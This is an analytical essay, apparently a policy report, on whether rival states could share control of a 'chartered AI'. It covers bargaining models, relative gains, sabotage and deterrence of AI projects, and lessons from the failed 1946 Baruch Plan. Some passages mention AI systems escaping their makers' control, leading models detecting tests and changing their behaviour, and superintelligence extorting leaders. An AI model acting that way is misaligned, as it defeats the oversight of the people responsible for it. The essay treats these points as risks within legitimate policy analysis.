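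Fudenberg and Koh conclude instead that restraint is harder to keep up when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety levels only once, so knowing about a rival only affects how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival they see speeding up by doing the same, which discourages cheating.

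Openness could help two states negotiating over a chartered AI to agree on their chances of winning the race and to police the deal. But if they showed each other their models, found that they were nearly even, and then failed to agree, the race they resumed could be more dangerous than before.

Critch and Russell's paper offers a way for parties to agree without settling who is right. In their example, a cake is either red or green. Alice is 90 percent sure that it's red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it's green. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If a robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, because both expect to win it. Critch and Russell prove more generally that an AI serving parties with different beliefs should, over time, give more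 weight to those whose predictions turn out to fit what it observes.

The overconfident states could make a similar bet. No fixed split would satisfy both, because the leader's minimum share of 0.67 and the follower's of 0.42 add up to more than 1. Suppose instead they agree that a later test will show who would have won, and that the winner will hold 80 percent of the control and the loser 20 percent. The leader, which is 80 percent confident of winning, expects an average share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, just above its minimum. The follower expects 0.5, which is also above its minimum.

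Unlike Alice and Bob, who can't change the colour of the cake, states could change the result of a test, and with so much at stake they would race to do it. Testing the models as they stood on the day of signing would remove the reason to race, but it would measure only who was ahead that day, which is just part of what the two governments disagree about. Critch and Russell also assume that each side knows what the other believes, whereas real negotiators would lie about it.

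Even an honest bargain can encourage racing if shares follow strength. In the first example, a leader that raises its chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent raises its minimum share from 0.51 to 0.59. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm partly because arms influence how they settle other disputes. Computing power could play the same role. The prospect of a negotiation might then speed up the race, as each side trains larger models to improve its terms.

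### States that care about being ahead

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own share. Many scholars of international relations think that states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with others. A government might turn down a deal that would make it richer because its rival would gain even more.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this idea to the AI race. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's capability. A country therefore loses security if it slows down to improve safety while its rival races, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that destroys both countries, though avoiding one is the main reason to sign any agreement.

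It is easy to put such a term back into the minimum-share calculation. Suppose each state values an outcome at its own share of control minus half its rival's share, and values catastrophe at zero. In the first example, the minimum shares rise from 0.51 and 0.34 to about 0.56 and 0.39. A deal is still possible, but the surplus shrinks from 16 percent to 5 percent. If each state subtracts all of its rival's share, there is no surplus.

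This last result arises because a state that cares only about the difference between itself and its rival would be as happy with the end of the world as with an even split, since both leave that difference at zero. No sensible government thinks this way. Governments are usually said to worry about relative gains because a stronger rival could become a threat, and a government that worries about threats to its survival should worry about extinction too.

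Political scientists have argued over how much relative gains matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concludes that they impede cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more than two. Snidal also finds that they matter much less if the situation wasn't already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The first finding is bad news for a chartered AI, because only two states are serious competitors for the lead today. The second is more encouraging. Roussel and colleagues' Trust range isn't a prisoner's dilemma, since each state there would rather pause if it could count on the other to pause.

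Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' worry that rivals will gain more to the constraints they face, not to a basic preference. A rival's gain is alarming if the rival can later use it to attack, but it needn't be if force is not a realistic option. A chartered AI that reliably prevented either side from building a decisive advantage would therefore remove much of the reason for caring who got more. But states might still fight over their shares because they doubted that the AI would be reliable.

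The dispute continued in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Joseph Grieco, a leading defender of the view that relative gains often block cooperation, objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. This second objection has some force for AI. Even a state with no fear of attack might want to be ahead for prestige, or so that its companies set the world's standards, and a chartered AI limited to dangerous training runs would address neither motive.

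Ideology raises a similar difficulty. American officials may fear an AI shaped by the Chinese Communist Party's values, and Chinese officials may fear one that promotes liberal democracy. If each government mainly wants to keep its own political system at home, a charter can promise that to both without weakening either promise. But if either wants its values to prevail everywhere, any gain for one is a loss for the other.

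The hardest case is a government that would rather risk everyone's death than live under its rival. Cold War Americans who said "better dead than red" claimed this preference. Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't analyse this case, which would mean an enmity above 1 in their model. If such a government prefers victory to catastrophe twice as strongly as it prefers catastrophe to defeat, the surplus in the first example again falls to 5 percent, by the same arithmetic as for relative gains.

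The Cold War suggests that few governments act on such slogans. The American, Soviet and Chinese governments tolerated one another's political systems for decades rather than start a nuclear war. But each kept control of its own country, and a government that expected a chartered AI to take that away might see very little value in a share of control.

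## How well could a leader do without a deal?

A leading power that expected to win the AI race and dictate terms afterwards would have almost no reason to share control. How good that prospect is depends on what winning would bring and whether rivals would try to stop it.

### What would winning bring?

The argument for a decisive advantage starts with AI that does AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Each generation works faster than the last, and a country that began a few months ahead could end up far ahead. It could then put superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly such a country could invent and field new ones.

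In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for this advantage to be decisive. The jump in military power has to be sudden, or other states would see it coming and catch up or intervene. It also has to overcome nuclear weapons, because the leader can't force a state to do very much while that state can still destroy the leader's cities.

A leader might not need weapons if it could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought has examined this possibility, which depends heavily on how fast AI makes economies grow. Suppose two economies are identical except that one runs a year ahead of the other. If each doubles in size every 20 years, the leader is about 4 percent larger. If each doubles every year, it is twice as large, and if each doubles every month, it is about 4,000 times as large. A one-year lead that matters little today could therefore become overwhelming.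 But the leader would have to find enough energy and materials to keep growing at that speed, and its rivals would have to stay behind throughout.

Winning could also mean that other states join the leader's institutions because staying out would leave them worse off. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this go-it-alone power. A strong state changes the status quo, and others then join on its terms even if they would have preferred things as they were. One of his cases is Mexico, which sought free trade with the United States after Canada already had it. Such a state could found a chartered AI with a few allies, write the charter to suit itself, and offer the benefits only to members. But this works only on states that the leader can safely leave out. If China can build its own superintelligence, a charter without China doesn't stop the race, and China has little reason to accept terms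 written by the United States.

Fearon, whose model of bargaining and war also applies to this race, thinks winning it would bring less than the racers suppose. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI will not end countries' vulnerability to nuclear attack. To escape it, the winner would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and buried stockpiles at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Even if the winner had a perfect missile shield, a rival could still smuggle small bombs into the country the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

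Fearon points to North Korea, which nobody can safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and a fiftieth of China's population. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match. The weaker side can always bid by raising the risk of nuclear war, and it may outbid a stronger opponent that cares less about the outcome.

A loser that keeps its nuclear weapons therefore keeps some control over its future. Suppose the loser keeps 30 percent of the control in the earlier example, where the leader had a 60 percent chance of winning. The leader's minimum share then falls from 0.51 to 0.45, and the follower's rises from 0.34 to 0.39.

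Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a reason to be uncertain about Fearon's conclusion, but it gives a leader no evidence that the gamble would succeed.

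The jump in power might not be sudden either. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Companies would then need years to test discoveries and build factories, so there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

### How far ahead is the United States?

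In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many benchmark results into a single capability score and measures how long Chinese models take to match the best American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four to eight months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. Neither covers models that companies have not released.

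How much a seven-month lead matters depends on the speed of the recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it takes months to years to produce superintelligence. If it takes three months, a leader seven months ahead could finish before its rival began. If it takes two years, the rival would start its own recursion while the leader still had 17 months to go. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, expect the gap to be too short for anyone to reshape the international order. They also think that neither country would know how long the lead would last, which would discourage dramatic moves.

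A leader could also lose its advantage to spies. A trained model consists of a file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". Better security has drawbacks, however. Intense surveillance might put off talented researchers, and moving the work to a few guarded sites would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

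The United States does not make everything it needs either. Taiwan manufactures a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the machines that print their finest circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in chip-making equipment, and it restricted exports of several in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States. Strictly speaking, then, no country can build the most capable AI without foreign help, although the United States comes closest.

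Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could do this to slow the United States without attacking it, and the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would have leverage too. But chips already in data centres would keep working. Supply-chain pressure is therefore more useful against a leader that needs several more years than against one that thinks it is months from winning, because the latter could put up with the shortage.

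The leader's own systems may be a bigger problem than its suppliers. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system strong enough to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. If it improved fast enough to leave all rivals behind, its makers would have little time to work out how to control it, and they might not know if they had failed. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. A larger lead would help, because the leader could slow down to take more care and still stay ahead.

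### Would rivals sabotage the project?

A rival might also act before the leader won. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the rival could not safely wait, because its survival would be at risk if the leader lost control of a superintelligence, and it would be at the leader's mercy otherwise. The rival would therefore try to disable the project first. Since each side could expect this from the other, neither would try to pull decisively ahead. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

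A state might begin the sabotage by secretly degrading a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, these centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for this kind of sabotage: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage each other's programmes, but not that it works between equals. The Allies were already at war with Germany, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea built an arsenal anyway.

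Under MAD, neither side had a reason to attack first because the other could strike back, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. Mazarr thinks this inverts what kept the Cold War peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but say that MAIM needs to hold for only a few years, until states can set up something more stable. They also note that sabotage can deter even when it isn't retaliation and nobody knows who carried it out.

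A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know how far the project has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether researchers inside have found a better way to train models. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections and checks on the location of chips will eventually supplement spying. But these would require rivals to cooperate, and a leader close to winning might refuse.

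The threshold for an attack is also hard to set. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the point at which AI research becomes fully autonomous, which they call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would probably take longer, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if it didn't. But AI research may be automated gradually, with no clear moment to act. Rendall and colleagues think today's coding agents arguably already show the early stages of a recursion, and nobody has bombed a data centre in response.

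Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threshold can stay vague. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because everybody would notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid.

If states don't know when to attack, they may attack too early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Strong defences could make this worse because, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), projects that became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage would leave rivals with only missile threats. The mildest response a well-defended leader could face would then be an act of war.

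Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They recommend agreeing on steps of escalation and advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but it should not reassure a leader, which would face the dangers whatever their cause.

The saboteurs might fail. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He is probably right if the aim is to destroy a country's whole AI industry. An attack on only the largest training cluster would be easier, and might delay a leader long enough to matter.

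Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop. The same RAND researchers observe that halting its own programme leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it. If a leader loses the programme either way, it may as well try to finish. The objection is persuasive when the alternative to racing is a halt, but less so when the alternative is a chartered AI. A leader that signs gets a share of control, which it would lose by racing and being sabotaged. Suppose sabotage had a one-in-four chance of ruining the leader in the 60 percent example. Racing would then be worth 0.36 to it instead of 0.48, and it would accept a smaller share.

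### Would they go to war?

Sabotage becomes preventive war when a state uses force now because it expects to be much weaker later. Karl Mueller of RAND, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, says AI will lead to such a war only if leaders become frightened or ambitious enough to consider attacking and deterrence fails. He thinks people pay too much attention to the first condition. States have always had reasons to fight, yet wars between them are rare, especially since 1945.

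Rendall and colleagues give several more reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the other side's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary computing. But governments have risked war with a nuclear power before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take that risk if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion in the other country. They also fear that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war.

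China might not even want to stop the United States. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results, and then put them to better use. Spying would help that plan, while sabotage would get in its way. RAND adds that countries that lose the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding the disruption it causes. A Chinese government that believed this would have less reason to attack, and less reason to give up control to avoid losing.

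War is most likely when a government thinks it is about to lose everything. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its prospects without one looked so bad. Such a belief can lead to war even when it is wrong. If Fearon is right that AI can't overcome nuclear weapons, a Chinese leadership that thought otherwise might still strike.

Mueller sets out three ways to prevent an attack. The first is to make an attack likely to fail by defending, hiding or duplicating facilities. This is expensive, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The second is to threaten retaliation, which works better against missiles than against an untraceable cyberattack. The third is to make the rival less afraid of losing, for example by sharing technology or deliberately leaving some facilities vulnerable.

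These can work against one another. A project can't be protected as well as possible and still be vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that strengthen one side without threatening the other, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases a whole policy on such resilience as an alternative to an all-out race.

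Mueller also advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI will do for it militarily. Trump does the opposite when he proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. The slogan may help justify AI spending at home, but it also gives Beijing reason to think that China must not lose.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build superintelligence would have to avoid or withstand an attack by a rival, keep control of its AI, and preserve its own political system. They say this holds even if the racers are right that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Preserving the political system could be difficult because whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad. An American victory might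 therefore greatly benefit a few officials or executives while doing very little for Congress or the voters.

Spying puts the racer in a dilemma. If rivals can steal its work, they can keep up. If they can't, they may attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either.
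- They might not know how close the leader was, which is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres.
- They might think they could still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The leader could escape this dilemma. A rival that steals some secrets but misses others could fall behind while staying hopeful enough not to attack. It might also hold back for the reasons Rendall and colleagues give.

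Katzke and Futerman then describe the race as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each therefore wants to match the other's choice, as in Roussel and colleagues' Trust range. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine, so even weak inspections might be enough to persuade it.

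But those numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If a lone racer got 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman even give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and, if it doesn't build one, a 20 percent chance that China will. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it races. If racing also carried a 15 percent chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, and the United States would do better to hold back. Inspections could also reverse the decision if they cut the chance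 of a secret Chinese project to below 10 percent.

Whether racing defeats itself depends on the probabilities, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that racing is riskier than its advocates admit, and that two rational states would usually prefer a halt they could verify. A leader that can't get such a halt might still be right to race. They propose a treaty against building superintelligence, so their argument doesn't show that a leader should prefer a chartered AI to such a treaty.

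### A larger lead is also a larger threat

A rival that fears defeat may attack the leader rather than let it keep its advantage. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If winning is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, racing is worth 0.72 to the leader and 0.08 to the follower. Suppose the follower could also bomb the leader's data centres, with a one-in-four chance of making the race even again and a three-in-four chance of a nuclear war that ruins both countries. An even race is worth 0.4 to each, so the attack is worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 to the follower, slightly more than racing. A follower with a 40 percent chance of winning would not attack, because racing would be worth 0.32 to it.

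The attack would also reduce the leader's prospects from 0.72 to 0.1. A leader that expected the attack would therefore accept about 11 percent of the control under a chartered AI with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, instead of the 76 percent it would otherwise demand.

In these figures, defeat is rated no better than nuclear war, which makes the attack look far more sensible than it would to most governments. If the Chinese government expected to keep its nuclear weapons and stay in power after losing the race, it would have much more to lose by attacking. Its threat to attack would then be less believable, and the leader could safely ask for more.

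American negotiators therefore can't assume that every extra month of lead will get them better terms. If Beijing believes the American lead is large, it may accept a smaller share, but it may also be more likely to attack. Because Chinese leaders will probably use the same intelligence reports for both decisions, the United States would struggle to get the first effect without the second.

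## Why did the 1946 offer to share atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and put atomic energy under an international authority. The offer is the closest precedent for a leading power ceding control of a decisive technology, although people rather than an AI would have run the authority. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb in 1949.

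Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They point out that the plan was more intrusive than anything the new United Nations Charter required of its members. The US government could consider such a radical plan because many people expected the next big war to destroy whole cities, and because the last one had made ordinary politics seem to have failed. The physicists who had built the bomb also lobbied hard for international control.

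### An authority that would own the mines

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission. A State Department committee then asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, what the United States should propose there. They wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), named after the two officials who led the work.

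The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police dangerous plants run by rival governments, so they wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium mines and all plants that could make material for bombs. States could still run power stations under licence. If anyone else operated a dangerous plant, that alone would prove a violation, whatever the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

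The consultants acknowledged that sharing information might end the United States' monopoly a year or so sooner, but they expected it to end anyway, probably within five to twenty years. They said the Authority had to begin by getting control of raw materials, but left the timing of most other steps to negotiation. They also reassured their American readers that if the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", and Soviet officials could draw the same conclusion.

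President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch kept the Authority but made the plan tougher and friendlier to private business. His speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for swift punishment of any state that made a bomb, obstructed the Authority's work or seized one of its plants. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. Baruch also insisted that no state be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a state that seized one of the plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

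The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, while a committee worked out how to police the ban. The Security Council veto would stay. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reports that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in favour of Baruch's approach that day.

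Baruch and Gromyko argued a great deal about the veto, which probably mattered less than either suggested. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, whether or not the violator cast a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and think Baruch made so much of the issue in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

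### Who would have to go first?

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle, because either side could have quit partway through. The table shows roughly what each side would have held if the deal had collapsed after a given step. Baruch left the full timetable to a future charter, so the second row is a guess.

| Last step completed | United States holds | Soviet Union holds |
|---|---|---|
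| Baruch: survey of uranium supplies | Bombs, factories and new knowledge of Soviet resources | A bomb programme that is now easier to find |
| Baruch: Authority takes over dangerous plants | Bombs, and the Authority's plants on American soil | Any of the Authority's plants on Soviet soil |
| Baruch: American bombs disposed of | Its share of the plants, and long experience | Its share of the plants, and newly shared knowledge |
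| Gromyko: all bombs destroyed | Experience, but no bombs | A much larger army in Europe, and a secret bomb programme |

Zaidi and Dafoe say that the order of steps in Baruch's plan contained a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would learn a lot from the survey while giving up very little, and could then abandon the plan with almost no loss. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman in 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

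This can ruin a deal that both sides would like to complete. Suppose full control is worth 1 and a completed agreement is worth 0.75 to each side. (These values can total more than 1 because both sides escape an arms race.) If the deal collapses, the two sides divide control according to their strength, which at the start gives the United States 0.7 and the Soviet Union 0.3. Both therefore prefer the completed agreement.

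But suppose the survey shifts the balance to 0.8 and 0.2. The United States would now do better by walking out, since 0.8 is more than 0.75. Soviet leaders who expected this would never allow the survey, because it would leave them with 0.2 instead of 0.3. Gromyko's sequence has the same problem in reverse. If destroying the American bombs first gave the Soviet Union 0.8, the Soviet Union would have reason to walk out, and the United States would refuse to start.

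On these numbers, a timetable can work only if neither side's position ever rises above 0.75. Many small steps, taken by both sides at once, might achieve that. For example, the United States could have scrapped one bomb for each Soviet region that inspectors surveyed. But it had only about seven bombs in January 1946, and scrapping them one at a time would have revealed how few there were. The number was so secret that American war planners were assuming they had 196. The Soviet Union's difficulty was that it could not hide a mine or a laboratory again once inspectors had seen it.

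In December 1945, the State Department had briefly tried a looser plan that allowed a later stage to begin before an earlier one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes omitted important passages about stages from the proposal he took to Moscow that month. This upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### What did each side expect without a deal?

In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped his scientists, as did an official American report explaining how the bomb worked. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, he expected either to catch up or to make up the difference with conventional forces, and he doesn't seem to have been very afraid of an arms race. If he refused the offer, he could therefore expect a few dangerous years followed by something like equality.

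The deal looked dangerous to Stalin. Inspectors could find his atomic plants and make them easier to bomb. This was a reasonable fear, since several American generals favoured a preventive war while only the United States had the bomb. Inspectors might also weaken his hold on a closed society. He had little reason to trust the proposed Authority, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any controlling organisation would "in reality" probably be American.

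American leaders overestimated how well the United States would do without an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he believed controlled 97 percent of output by December 1945. Because the effort was secret, few people were in a position to challenge his estimate. Two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, much closer to their estimate than to Groves's.

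The United States thus expected a long monopoly, while the Soviet Union expected to end it soon. The overconfident racers discussed earlier have the same problem, except that in 1946 only one side was badly wrong. If Truman had known that his monopoly would last just three more years, he might have asked for less in return for giving it up. But Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of Soviet progress could also have rallied support for a preventive strike.

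### Did the Americans mean it?

The Americans behind the offer were not equally committed to it. Zaidi and Dafoe see every sign that Oppenheimer and the other consultants thought their plan could work. Truman was interested enough to let a proposal go ahead, but gave up on it by mid-1946 as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Byrnes had set up the committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy.

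Baruch's commitment is the hardest to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it was weak at best. He thought his plan went as far as the United States safely could, and he was content to see it fail because failure would leave his country dominant. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted because "we've got it and they haven't". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the historian Shane Maddock goes further and argues that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

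OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official American history, gives a more favorable account of the United States. It says that the country had rapidly sent its soldiers home, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, and would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. A government with those concerns could still sincerely want the controls.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, as saying that Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the stockpile and sharing secrets. Lewis adds that people at the time generally accepted that the Soviet Union would reject Baruch's terms on inspections and the veto.

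Lewis's last point makes the offer poor evidence of what the United States would have given up. A country risks very little by making an offer that everyone expects the other side to refuse, as with China's calls today for strict global rules on AI. Maddock's claim needs more evidence, because it requires Baruch to have wanted a refusal from the start. Baruch's confidence that America could get what it wanted is just as consistent with bargaining hard for a deal. Even if he was sincere, his order of steps let a later president back out after the Soviet Union had revealed its secrets, and Stalin had to plan for that.

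The Soviet offer was no more generous. Historians think Moscow never expected Washington to accept Gromyko's plan and put it forward mainly for propaganda. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where he would keep his veto. The historian David Holloway, who describes the cables approving it in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns that they don't show Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. One of the Soviet delegation's advisers had complained that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification.

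At the end of December, the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Token debate continued into 1948.

### Could any terms have satisfied both?

American negotiators could have improved the plan without giving up much by dropping the veto clause and timing the two sides' concessions more evenly. Inspections seem to have been a much harder problem. Access thorough enough to convince Washington that the Soviets had no secret bomb would also have revealed targets for an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any arrangement could have reassured the United States without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his country's existence.

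Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, at first wanted to give the Soviet Union atomic information in exchange for political liberalisation, which was close to asking Stalin to give up his system of government. By September 1945 he had dropped this condition. He now suggested that the Soviet Union refrain from building a bomb, while the West shared peaceful atomic technology and promised not to use its own bombs. The second proposal was more realistic, but it had no safeguards against cheating by either side.

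Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, and that a clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved it. They think success would have needed a very different world, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or in which the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia or were more equal in military power. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and said Stalin knew that Truman would not give up his.

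If Gromyko was right, no agreement in 1946 would have been acceptable to both sides. The strongest reason to doubt this is that nobody tested a plan requiring equal steps from both sides while the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs. In January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and international control take effect simultaneously, according to an American chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. By then it had its own bombs and far less to fear from going first.

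### What is different about AI?

The United States and China are much closer together in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, so Washington and Beijing could make similar concessions on the same day, such as halting all training runs above a given size. Zaidi and Dafoe think greater equality is one of the changes that might have helped in 1946. A government is also less likely to misjudge a rival's progress by 17 years when companies in both countries release models that anyone can test, although it could still be wrong about models kept secret.

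The country that is behind in AI may also have more to lose by refusing than the Soviet Union did in 1946. Stalin could accept coming second because a country gains little from more bombs once it can reliably strike back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful. A Chinese government that expected second place to be worthless would have a stronger reason to sign than Stalin did, but both it and the United States would also have a stronger reason to cheat.

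Cheating would also be easier with AI, because an authority could count and dismantle bombs, but nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a trained model. The 1946 consultants hoped to separate safe uses of atomic energy from dangerous ones by "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding a substance to make it useless in a bomb. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. Safe and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated this way either, since the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software.

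The US government owned the bombs it offered to give up, but today's leading American models belong to private companies whose customers and investors expect them to build better ones. To make an offer like Baruch's, Washington would have to take control of those companies' most valuable work or force them to stop it. AI already matters far more to the economy than atomic energy did in 1946, so the sacrifice would be larger. Even Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry than the consultants had wanted.

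The biggest difference is that a chartered AI would itself be an example of the technology it controlled. Baruch wanted his Authority to be "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might fail to recognise a violation. By the same reasoning, a chartered AI would have to be at least as capable as any system it supervised, and its members would have to build the kind of system they feared. A state that copied the chartered AI and had enough chips could also start using it almost at once, whereas Baruch thought a state would need up to a year to produce a bomb from a seized atomic plant.

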